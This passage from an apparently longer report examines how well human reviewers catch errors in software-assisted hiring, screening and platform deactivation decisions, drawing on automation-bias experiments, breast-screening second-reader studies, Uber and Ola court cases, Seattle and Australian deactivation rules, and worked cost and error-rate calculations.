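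For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured the white applicants 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. When the AI's bias was milder and modelled on real language models, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Even people who called the recommendations poor were swayed by them in some conditions.

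This is strong evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show that the participants would have ignored a document proving the software wrong. The four applicants were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and nothing in a résumé contradicted the advice. The participants reproduced a pattern in the AI's advice that they could hardly have seen in any single choice.

Professionals behaved very differently in a European Commission experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each participant chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people, either to hire for an adding-up task or to lend money to, and earned more if the chosen person performed well. One group decided alone,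 a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

These participants mostly disregarded the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed which gender participants favoured. People deciding alone favoured women, people with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and people with the generic AI favoured men.

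Most participants would have earned more by following either AI, and their distrust did not protect the applicants. A manager who is sceptical of software in general may be no better at finding its mistakes than one who trusts it.

### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested in three experiments whether a second opinion helps a decision-maker notice that the software is wrong. These experiments also tested a first check rather than a second-level review, because the second opinion went to the decision-maker and nobody could overturn the result.

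In the first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw the answer of an AI that was right about 15 of the reviews, and some also saw another worker's answer. Second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong (by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations) and when it was right (by 0.14 to 0.22). The effect was smaller when the AI was right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

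A second experiment with 516 people found much the same, whether participants thought the other opinion came from a person or another AI. Accuracy fell in two of its four versions. In the third experiment, 336 people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the other worker usually agreed with the AI. This fits the idea that people have some sense of when the software needs checking.

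The advice was sometimes poor. The most contrary advisers agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews, so they can't have been right more than 55% of the time. The participants were also in a hurry. In the first experiment the median time for the whole task was 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. The results are probably better evidence of how rushed people combine two answers than of what a careful reviewer would do.

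### Second readers in breast screening

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested a true second-level review in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Five radiologists and a commercial AI first read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then examined every case with a first reader's marks visible, and could confirm or dismiss those marks or add their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the first reader was the AI or a person, and whether the second reader knew which.

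| First reading | Number | Second reader kept it | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 201 | 193 (49%) |
| Correctly found a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 943 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings (48%) and overturned 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%). When first readings were equally wrong, the second readers' odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI as if it came from a colleague, which is the opposite of automation bias. But the AI raised more false alarms to begin with, and the second readers did not make up for this. Final accuracy was 80.8% after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one.

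The rates also imply that a second reviewer helps only if first decisions are wrong fairly often. Suppose she reviews 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. She would correct 48 of those but wrongly overturn 47 correct ones, for almost no gain. If 300 were wrong, she would correct 143 and wrongly overturn 36. Sossavi and colleagues warn against applying their correction rates to routine screening, because their sample contained unusually many cancers, and the rates for employment decisions could be quite different. The arithmetic is still a reason to concentrate on decisions that someone has grounds to doubt. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Interviewing a weak applicant wastes an hour, while upholding a mistaken dismissal leaves someone without her job. Reinstating a person who harassed colleagues is serious too.

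A much larger study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), found the same two-sided effect using the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres. Normally two people read each mammogram, and a pair of readers arbitrates when they disagree. The researchers replaced the second reader with Google's AI and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases from the AI and all-human versions of the process.

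In the AI version, the first reader or the AI flagged 11.8% of the women without cancer for recall. Arbitration cut this to 3.2%, and the final results were about as accurate as with two human readers. However, the pairs overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. For 80 of them, doctors had originally found the cancer only after symptoms appeared or at the next screening round.

Some of these reversals were reasonable. The AI had failed to mark the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 women whose tumours the researchers could locate. Readers who see nothing suspicious in the area the software marked have good reason to disagree with it. Similarly, an employer's reviewer could overturn a sound rejection because the software gave a poor reason for it, so she should also look at the other evidence.

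### How one mistake passes two reviewers

Employers may assume that two checks catch nearly everything. Suppose software produces 1,000 wrong rejections, and the first-level check and the second-level review would each miss 30% of errors. The first check lets 300 through. If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, she misses 30% of those 300, and 90 wrong rejections survive:

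0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

If the second reviewer follows the first, all 300 errors survive, or 30%, and the review has added only cost and delay. Between these extremes, the share that survives is 0.09 + 0.21*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 19.5%, more than twice what an employer would expect from independent reviewers. The calculation also assumes that all 300 cases reach the second reviewer, but most would not when review happens only on request.

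Reviewers can make the same errors without deferring to each other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on doctors who use language models, points out that people and software may both fail on ambiguous or unusual cases. In mammography, lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. In the screening results above, the second readers reached the right answer in 95% of cases when the first reading was right and in 48% when it was wrong. Anchoring may explain part of that gap, and part may be due to images that were difficult for everyone.

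Reviewers' errors also overlap when they have only the same evidence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes this problem in programming, where an AI reviewing another AI's code can only check the code against itself if it has no separate statement of what the code should do. Similarly, a manager who has only a score and a cut-off can confirm that 85 is less than 88, but she would need Elena's approval letter to see that the 85 is wrong.

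Discussion between reviewers doesn't necessarily remove shared errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that judges on a panel evaluating medical AI may talk each other into a wrong answer. Reviewers should therefore each write down a conclusion before they talk.

### Does human oversight excuse bad software?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks the reassurance that legal scholars and software vendors may take from a human reviewer is dangerous. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that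 person when something goes wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the case. Private employers face no such public review, but before buying a tool they could test whether their reviewers catch planted errors.

European lawmakers have instead tried to improve the overseer. The EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires developers to help users stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough, because the bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system, which developers don't control. Gaudeul and colleagues agree with Green that individual overseers are not enough. They would keep the overseers but add clear rules on when to override the AI and regular monitoring of the results.

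The screening studies partly counter Green's first point. Trained people with good evidence corrected many of the software's errors, and arbitration spared some women a needless recall. Green's evidence also concerns overseers who review cases without hearing from the people affected. Their work is closer to the nominal checks that the ICO found in British recruitment than to an appeal.

His second point is harder to answer, and it also applies to appeals. Australia's robo-debt scheme continued for years while a tribunal overturned individual debts. An employer whose appeals process works well may feel less pressure to replace a bad tool, because the people most likely to complain get what they want.

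### What changes the result

Wilson and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports hiding the score at first. The same participants who followed biased recommendations had chosen evenly when they saw none. But a reviewer who opens the score later may still change a correct judgement. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) measured this by having participants estimate the proportion of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI's help, and counting the correct estimates that became wrong after bad advice. An employer could run the same test on its reviewers.

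Hiding the software's score from second reviewers is different from hiding that software was involved. In the French screening study, the rate at which second readers corrected errors rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they were told who had made the first reading. These radiologists had read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, so they knew what to look for. But knowing about a flaw does not always stop it from influencing reviewers. The European professionals were told that the generic AI took account of gender and nationality, and were shown which groups it preferred, yet its advice still shifted their choices against women and Italians.

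**Written reasons.** None of these experiments isolates the effect of requiring written reasons, so the case for requiring them rests mainly on accountability and the needs of the next reviewer. When the reasons are written does seem to matter. In a flight simulation study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that cockpit automation led some pilots to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A manager who explains a dismissal weeks later could similarly recall, in good faith, evidence that was not in the file.

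**Training.** Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and traits, before choosing applicants. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In an aviation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the system, but did not help them notice problems it had failed to report. Training may likewise help a reviewer question a low score, but it is less likely to help her notice a qualification that the software left out.

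The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. An employer creates the same problem if confirming a rejection takes one click but reversing it takes a form and two signatures. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green making a similar point about workload, that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases.

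The default outcome when time runs out also matters. In the simulation in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes to check whether a court case met a list of requirements, and the website marked any unfinished item as satisfied. An employer builds a similar bias into its process if it lets the original decision stand whenever a reviewer misses a deadline.

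When two people share a check, each may leave it to the other. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Partners who expected only the team's result to count each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, they worked as hard as people on their own, and pairs did better than individuals. Employers should therefore record what each reviewer checked and later tell reviewers which of their decisions were wrong.

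Telling people they are accountable may achieve little. It made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study, although those who personally felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. It also matters whom the reviewer answers to. In interviews after the European experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, so a reviewer whose boss wants fewer reversals will probably reverse fewer decisions.

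### From the laboratory to an appeal

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias among people who know their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks similar to their usual work, and the remaining studies of such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The hiring experiments don't fully fit this pattern, since the European professionals also failed to prevent discrimination, but they were choosing people to add up numbers or repay a small loan, which was not their usual work.

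A complaint gives the reviewer a specific reason to think that the decision is wrong, which almost no experimental participant had. It can also bring new evidence. Warren and colleagues' arbitrators sometimes had a woman's earlier mammograms to compare, and said that these changed their decision in 60% of such cases. The share was 66% among the women with cancer whom they wrongly decided not to recall. New evidence clearly influences reviewers, but it can mislead them, so they have to test it as carefully as they test the score.

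Other differences make a workplace review harder than the experiments. Radiologists eventually learn from biopsies and follow-up whether they were right, while a recruiter almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. No participant in the experiments had to overrule a manager they would keep working with. As with the pymetrics rejections, nobody looking at one applicant's file could detect the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues simulated.

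Reviews are therefore most likely to work for people like Elena, who can provide a document that contradicts the score and explains why it is wrong. If an applicant can say only that she deserved better, her reviewer has the same résumé and recommendation as the first recruiter. That reviewer is unlikely to reach a different answer without setting the recommendation aside and starting again from the résumé.

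## Where have such reviews been tried, and what happened?

Platform workers have the longest public record of contesting decisions that software made or shaped. A platform can close a driver's account overnight because of a fraud alert or a passenger's complaint, and the driver often has no manager to argue with. Since 2021, courts and tribunals have repeatedly had to determine what company staff did before an account was closed and how they responded when the driver objected.

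### Uber and Ola in the Dutch courts

The main case concerned four drivers who lost their accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation into Uber regarding automated individual decision-making*. Uber sent them notices accusing them of fraud but had no personal contact with them, according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber also told them the decisions were final and ruled out reactivation. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them without meaningful human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

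Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. This sounds like a stronger check than most employers have, and the district court accepted Uber's argument in March 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in Uber's decisions about drivers was little more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as fully automated. Uber had not shown what qualifications the two employees had or that they had really assessed each driver's case, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The second employee's signature did not help Uber, because the company had no convincing record of what either person had done.

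The appeal court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that would explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The EU Court of Justice has since taken a more flexible approach to trade secrets.

The drivers' case was about access to information, so the court did not decide whether any of them had committed fraud. Uber then failed to comply with the order. According to Eurofound, a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case involving two of the drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. This was more than two and a half years after the first ruling.

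An earlier order seems to have achieved more, but it is weak evidence about how Uber's human reviewers worked. In April 2021 a court told Uber to restore several drivers' accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court ruled by default because Uber had not appeared, so nobody had tested Uber's account of its reviewers.

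Drivers also sued Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. In 2021 the district court found that Ola's software alone had decided some deductions from drivers' pay. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22 and so entitled to demand human intervention (summarised in UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

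On appeal in 2023, the drivers won access to the data behind "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles", according to Privacy International. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, a notice from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute (IViR), reports that they were also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the systems that matched drivers with passengers, detected fraud and set prices. A driver who knows her fraud score and what raised it can at least begin to dispute it, which the Houston teachers could not do with their scores.

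### Seattle's internal challenge

The Dutch drivers had to go to court to establish that they were owed a review, but Seattle requires companies to offer one. The city's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, in effect since January 2025, covers workers who did at least 25% of their work in Seattle in the previous 180 days, or whose deactivation followed an incident in the city (Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Deactivation Compliant*). Temporary blocks count as deactivations. Companies must also have a written policy on what can lead to deactivation, and it must be reasonably related to running the platform safely and efficiently (Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources*).

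According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, a worker first challenges a deactivation with the company. She can sue once the company responds or 14 days after she submits the challenge, so the company gains nothing by ignoring her. The main limit on the city's powers is that, until June 2027, it can investigate whether a company followed certain procedures but not whether it had a permissible reason for the deactivation. Until then, if a company follows the procedures but gets the facts wrong, the worker has to find a lawyer.

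When Seattle opened an online portal for deactivation complaints in 2025, more than 30 workers got their accounts back immediately (Seattle Office of Labor Standards). Such fast reversals suggest that the companies had not examined these cases carefully the first time, or that they wanted to avoid an argument with the city. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many people complained. In the same document, the office reports 1,522 inquiries from workers, but these seem to cover all of Seattle's labour laws.

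Companies have had to send the city aggregated data every quarter since July 2025. That data could show how often internal challenges succeed, but the city does not seem to have published those figures yet.

Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, sued in 2024 to stop Seattle's deactivation ordinance. A federal appeals court refused to block it in March 2026, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). Colorado and Minnesota passed laws in 2024 that require ride-hailing companies to explain a driver's deactivation and reconsider it on request. Colorado drivers not covered by the state's AI law may therefore still be able to get a review. Neither state seems to have published results.

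### Australia's outside hearing

Australia lets platform workers challenge a deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that also hears employees' dismissal claims. A worker qualifies after at least six months of regular paid work through a platform (HR Legal, *Deactivation Disputes Enter a New Era*, 2025). Before deactivating an account, the platform must normally follow a government code, which requires it to send the worker a preliminary notice with enough information to answer and to let her respond with the help of a supporter who is not a lawyer.

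The Commission first asks whether the platform followed the code. If it did, the claim fails, because the Commission can find a deactivation unfair only if it was inconsistent with the code (Fair Work Commission, *Application for an unfair deactivation remedy*, 2025). If the platform broke the code, the Commission examines whether there was a valid reason for the deactivation. The platform must then prove that the worker probably did what the complaint alleged, and a more serious allegation needs stronger evidence. This second stage is close to a fresh assessment, since the platform's own conclusion carries little weight.

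*Closing Loopholes* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2026), the May draft of a statutory review of Australia's recent labour laws, has the best official figures. The Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* gives figures for ordinary employees.

| | Deactivated platform workers | Dismissed employees |
|---|---|---|
| Claims lodged | 380, from February to December 2025 | 4,841, from October to December 2025 |
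| Orders restoring the person's work | 8, up to 22 April 2026 | 6, from October to December 2025 |
| Time from claim to judgment | No average in either source. Two successful claims took 152 and 164 days | 110.5 days on average |

The Commission had dismissed 63 of the 380 deactivation claims by the end of 2025, mostly because it had no jurisdiction over them. The review does not break down the rest, which must include settlements, withdrawals and pending cases. The ratio of 8 to 380, about 2%, therefore does not measure the share of drivers who were right.

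The processing times are not directly comparable either, because the employees' average includes claims that the Commission dismissed on preliminary grounds, which probably took less time than a full hearing. Still, five months is a long time for a driver to wait without her income, especially compared with Seattle's 14 days.

### What the Commission found inside Uber's reviews

In April 2025, Uber deactivated Mohammad Hotak, who had driven for the company since 2020. He said that passengers had assaulted him after he asked them to stop using drugs in his car (Piper Alderman's *Uber driver to be paid lost pay following unfair deactivation*). Michael Kaine, the leader of the Transport Workers' Union, wrote in OwnerDriver that the passengers had falsely accused Hotak of threatening them with a baseball bat, and that Hotak had reported the incident to the police and Uber.

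Uber gave Hotak his account back after he filed a claim, then argued that the Commission could no longer order anything because he was already working. The Commission disagreed in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) and ordered his reactivation anyway so that it could also award lost pay. If Uber had won this point, a platform could have left a driver without income for months and avoided compensating them by reversing the decision just before the hearing.

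Uber Eats, the company's delivery arm, handled Tanzeel Ur Rehman's case similarly. On 30 December 2025, he filed a claim over his deactivation. The company did not contest that the deactivation was unfair and reactivated him 52 days later, but he still had to go to the Fair Work Commission for his lost pay. In both cases, the company could have reached the same result through its own review.

Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* describes a May 2026 case involving a driver who had faced complaints since 2022, including about speeding, tailgating and sexual comments. In January 2024 a passenger alleged that he had touched her without consent. Uber blocked his account, told him it had conducted a review, and let him back on. The Commission saw no evidence of what this internal review had involved.

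In June 2025 Uber sent the driver a preliminary notice that said passengers had reported him for "multiple instances of discrimination". When he asked for details, Uber's chatbot gave what the Commission called "nonsensical" replies. Uber deactivated him permanently two weeks later. Commissioner Oanh Thi Tran found that the notices were too vague for him to answer properly or to look for dashcam footage, and that Uber had not investigated enough.

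If the touching happened, a superficial review put a dangerous driver back on the road in 2024. If it didn't, an equally superficial process in 2025 may have cost an innocent man his income. A proper investigation would have protected both the passengers and the driver.

These cases are only partly about AI. Most depended on what passengers had said, and the published accounts rarely explain how much software contributed to the decision to close the account. Software's role is easier to see in the handling of objections, where a driver may exchange messages with a chatbot and never reach anyone who can change the result. The review notes that workers' advocates also worry about platforms using automated performance measures to trigger deactivations.

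### Proof or reasonable belief?

Uber's main complaint is that the Commission demands too much evidence. Of the eight successful cases, four involved allegations of serious misconduct, which in three cases included sexual harassment or assault. The Commission found those three deactivations unfair because Uber could not prove what had happened. Anwar Al Hussein, for example, had driven for Uber since 2016 when it removed him for "sexually inappropriate behaviour", which he denied (Fair Work Commission).

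Uber told the review that passengers' complaints can carry no weight unless the passenger is available for cross-examination, although the government had said that platform users would not normally expect to take part in a legal process. WESNET, a network of women's services, feared that victims of assault would have to testify and relive it. Uber wants the law changed so that a deactivation is fair if the company had reasonable grounds to believe there was a valid reason for it, even if the company cannot prove that the event happened.

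The draft review saw merit in this, asked for further views, and recommended that the government deal urgently with serious misconduct cases. Under the change, the outside reviewer would decide whether the platform had acted reasonably, rather than whether it was right. British dismissal law makes the same distinction. The change would keep more of the dangerous drivers off the road, but more drivers would also lose their work over things they had not done.

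The number of each is unknown. But a lower standard of proof would not excuse a platform that hardly investigates. Uber might well have lost the May 2026 case even under the test it proposed, because the Commission found that it had not given the driver enough information or investigated the complaints properly.

Deciding what to tell the driver is harder. Khan, an Uber Eats courier, won partly because the company had given him only a general summary of the complaint. Uber believed that the details would endanger the customer. A driver who doesn't know which trip a complaint concerns can't search for evidence about it, but naming the trip may identify the passenger. *Uber appeals against order to reinstate driver after 16 misconduct allegations*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the government has since announced that platforms may describe sexual harassment allegations in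 general terms. This protects complainants but makes an independent reviewer more important, because only someone outside the dispute can then see both the full complaint and the driver's answer.

Uber appealed against the May order, arguing that the Commission had given too little weight to evidence such as a passenger's photo showing the car at 119 km/h in a 100 km/h zone, and that Uber could not rely on patterns of behaviour. The second point matters because sixteen complaints from unconnected passengers are better evidence than one, even if none of them testifies. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber took its safety concerns to Victoria's transport regulator after another Commission decision.

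### When the appeal comes from a chatbot

Platforms have also won such disputes. Uber deactivated one driver in September 2025 after a fourth complaint, in which two passengers said he had talked about conspiracy theories and had ChatGPT recite his medical history. He sent Uber about 82 documents in his defence. HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Uber Driver to Pay Costs After AI-Generated Appeal Dismissed* reports that the Commission found Uber had followed the code and acted to protect passengers. He appealed within the Commission and then to the Federal Court, relying heavily on arguments written by a language model. The court dismissed his case in November 2026 (Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (2026)) and ordered him to pay Uber's costs.

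Deactivation claims have been a particular burden because the Commission could not reject them as frivolous or as having no reasonable prospects. HRD's *Uber driver's unfair deactivation claim proceeds despite reactivation to platform* attributes this to a deliberate exception in the law. In June 2026 the government introduced a bill to remove that exception and to let the Commission decide some matters on written submissions if both sides agree. Mondaq's *New Legislation To Address AI And The Fair Work Commission's Caseload Challenge* links the bill to a rise in claims of all kinds, driven largely by people who use AI to represent themselves.

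Dismissing hopeless claims quickly would leave more time for the others, but a driver with a good case who relies on a bad chatbot looks much like a driver with no case. Hotak's claim might easily have passed such a filter because he had a police report. A driver who had received only a vague notice would find it harder to show that his claim had prospects, because the platform would hold the evidence he needed.

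### What employers and software vendors offer

There is much less evidence from outside the platform economy. Many of the employers that gave evidence to the ICO let applicants contest a rejection, but the ICO's findings describe the procedures without reporting how often challenges succeed. No employer or hiring software vendor seems to have published how many rejected applicants asked for a human review, how many got one, or how many were returned to the hiring process. Applicants who are invited in a privacy notice to request human intervention therefore have little basis for judging their chances.

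For existing employees, there are a few figures, such as those for the appeal panels at Amazon and TRW, but companies rarely volunteer such figures. Neither company's figures separate decisions influenced by software from other decisions, and TRW's predate such software.

Vendors can often rerun a score, but they don't decide whom to hire, and they have legal reasons to emphasise this. A vendor that offered to review rejected applicants' results would weaken a defence like Workday's in the Mobley lawsuit. The employer may have no means of checking the score, as in Houston, so an applicant could go back and forth between vendor and employer.

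### Comparing internal and external review

No company has published success rates for its internal reviews alongside results from an outside tribunal, so the two cannot be compared directly. The success rates for Amazon's and TRW's panels and for American arbitration come from different decades and different kinds of cases, and they do not show whether internal or external review is more accurate.

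In Australia, the share of ordinary dismissals found unfair depends heavily on which cases are counted. From October to December 2025, 4,220 claims ended, all but 190 of them without a decision. The Commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair. The unfair dismissals made up about two-thirds of those 50 findings, but less than 1% of all claims that ended. Neither percentage measures how often employers' decisions were wrong.

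The cases that reach a decision are not typical, which could push drivers' success rate up or down. Kaine claims that Uber has reactivated many drivers to avoid closer scrutiny. If Uber reactivates drivers when it expects to lose, the Commission decides only the cases where Uber's position is stronger, and the success rate understates how often Uber's first decision was wrong. On the other hand, drivers with union support are more likely to persist, and unions choose cases they think they can win. Many other drivers never file because they don't know they have the right to, can't wait five months, or have already signed up with another platform.

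Hotak's and Rehman's cases suggest that company review and independent review work best together. Uber's staff restored both accounts, but only after the drivers had filed claims with an outside body. Seattle's portal had a similar effect for more than 30 workers in its first year. The prospect of an independent hearing seems to make companies reconsider decisions they had called final, and most drivers who benefit from this will not appear in tribunal statistics.

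## What does review cost, and how can an organisation tell whether it works?

The example in this section is invented, because employers don't seem to publish figures on reviews of rejected applicants. An employer could replace the example's figures with its own.

### Ten thousand rejections

An employer using a screening tool rejects 10,000 applicants in a year, 500 of them wrongly, as they should have had an interview. The employer offers review on request, and 4% of both the wrongly and the correctly rejected applicants ask for it. The reviewer therefore receives 400 cases, of which 20 are wrong rejections.

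The reviewer spends 30 minutes on each case, or 200 hours in total. She catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the sound decisions, roughly the same rates as the radiologists in the French screening study. She therefore corrects 10 errors, which is 2% of the employer's total, and sends 19 people to interviews they should not have had.

If the employer reviewed all 10,000 rejections by default, the work would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three people working full time for a year. The reviews would correct 250 errors but also reverse 475 sound decisions.

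| | Cases | Hours | Errors corrected | Sound decisions reversed | Share of all errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 400 | 200 | 10 | 19 | 2% |
| Better reviewer (catches 80%, wrongly reverses 2%) | 400 | 200 | 16 | 8 | 3% |
| Three times as many requests | 1,200 | 600 | 30 | 57 | 6% |
| 400 requests, 100 of them from wrongly rejected applicants | 400 | 200 | 50 | 15 | 10% |
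| Automatic review | 10,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 475 | 50% |
| Automatic review, better reviewer | 10,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 190 | 80% |

Automatic review costs 25 times as much as review on request, but it also corrects 25 times as many errors. Under both, each correction takes 20 hours of the reviewer's time, or $1,000 at $50 an hour. Review on request is cheaper mainly because it leaves 490 of the 500 errors uncorrected.

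Review on request becomes more efficient only if the people who ask are more likely than others to have a good case. In the fourth row, a fifth of the wrongly rejected applicants ask for a review, compared with about 3% of everyone else. The number of requests is unchanged, but the reviewer corrects five times as many errors, and each correction takes four hours. This improves efficiency more than hiring the better reviewer does. The most likely way to get more requests from people with a good case is to send applicants specific reasons, which would also save people with no case from asking.

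A reviewer can also make more wrong reversals than right ones, as she does in the first row. If *c* is the share of errors she catches and *w* is the share of sound decisions she wrongly reverses, her right reversals outnumber her wrong ones only when the share of wrong decisions among her cases is above

*w* / (*c* + *w*) = 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

In the first row, only 5% of her cases are wrong, which is tolerable in hiring because a wrong reversal leads to little more than an extra interview.

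The 200 hours don't include setting up the process. AFSA (2026), which represents American lenders, told Colorado's regulators that a company needs qualified reviewers, training, access to the primary evidence and a system for tracking cases, and can't responsibly build all this in a few weeks. Setup costs are much the same for 40 requests as for 400, so they burden small employers most. The 200 hours also exclude the applicants' time. If each of the 400 applicants spends an hour on her request, they spend twice as much time in total as the reviewer.

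### Why a reversal rate shows so little

The first reviewer in the table reverses 29 of 400 decisions, or 7.25%. The better reviewer reverses about 24, or 6%. An employer that compared only their reversal rates might conclude that the first was more thorough, even though she corrects fewer errors and makes more than twice as many new ones. Someone who reversed 29 decisions at random would match her rate but correct only one or two errors.

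Colorado's regulators ran into this problem when they stated in their August draft rules that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this implied a reviewer who confirmed a decision had not reviewed it properly. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had made a similar point about first-level checks, arguing that what counts is whether a person has the practical ability and authority to override the software, not how often they do it. Participants at the October hearing also raised whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the outcome changed, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

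The Chamber is right that confirming a sound decision can be good work. But if a reviewer never reverses a decision, an outsider can't tell whether she has the authority to do so. If she confirms all 400 decisions, her reversal rate is zero whether she was right every time or missed about 20 errors because 5% of the decisions were wrong. The employer therefore needs another way to measure her accuracy.

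### One reversal, a hundred corrections

Suppose that 100 of the 500 wrong rejections happen because the tool misreads employment dates in one CV format. On average, four of the 20 wrong decisions under review would come from this fault, and the reviewer would catch two. If she only arranges interviews for those two people, the other 98 stay rejected.

If the reviewer reports the fault instead, a technician might spend 25 hours finding the 150 rejected CVs in that format. The reviewer then spends 75 hours checking them and, because she knows what to look for, might find 90 of the 100 errors. Spending the same 100 hours on more reviews of the usual kind would correct five errors. Repairing the tool also protects next year's applicants from the same fault.

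The comparison depends on errors having a common cause. If the other 400 errors all have different causes, a technician could spend days on one of them and find that it affected nobody else.

### How to spend limited hours

Most employers would review the most serious cases first. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, warned Colorado that extending the same duties to routine operational matters would leave fewer resources for people who had lost a job or been turned down for one. The point is fair, although the group's members would prefer fewer duties. But an error in a serious case does more harm without necessarily being more likely, and an employer that always reviews dismissals first may never get to its applicants. It could reserve some review hours for applicants and start with those whose vacancy is still open, since a review can help them most.

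**Random samples.** An employer that looks only at contested cases learns nothing about the other 9,600 rejections, which include 480 of the errors. It can pick 200 of these at random and have someone assess each one afresh. The share she would reverse isn't the share that were wrong, because she makes mistakes too, but the employer can correct for this if it knows her accuracy:

error rate = (share reversed − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

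The first reviewer would reverse about 7.25% of the sample, and (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05) gives the true error rate of 5%. With only 200 files, however, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so as far as the employer could tell, the tool might have made no mistakes. The better reviewer reduces the margin to about four points. A small sample can still reveal a fault that nobody has complained about, but to estimate the error rate more precisely, an employer should give samples to its best reviewers and combine the results over several years, provided the tool hasn't changed much.

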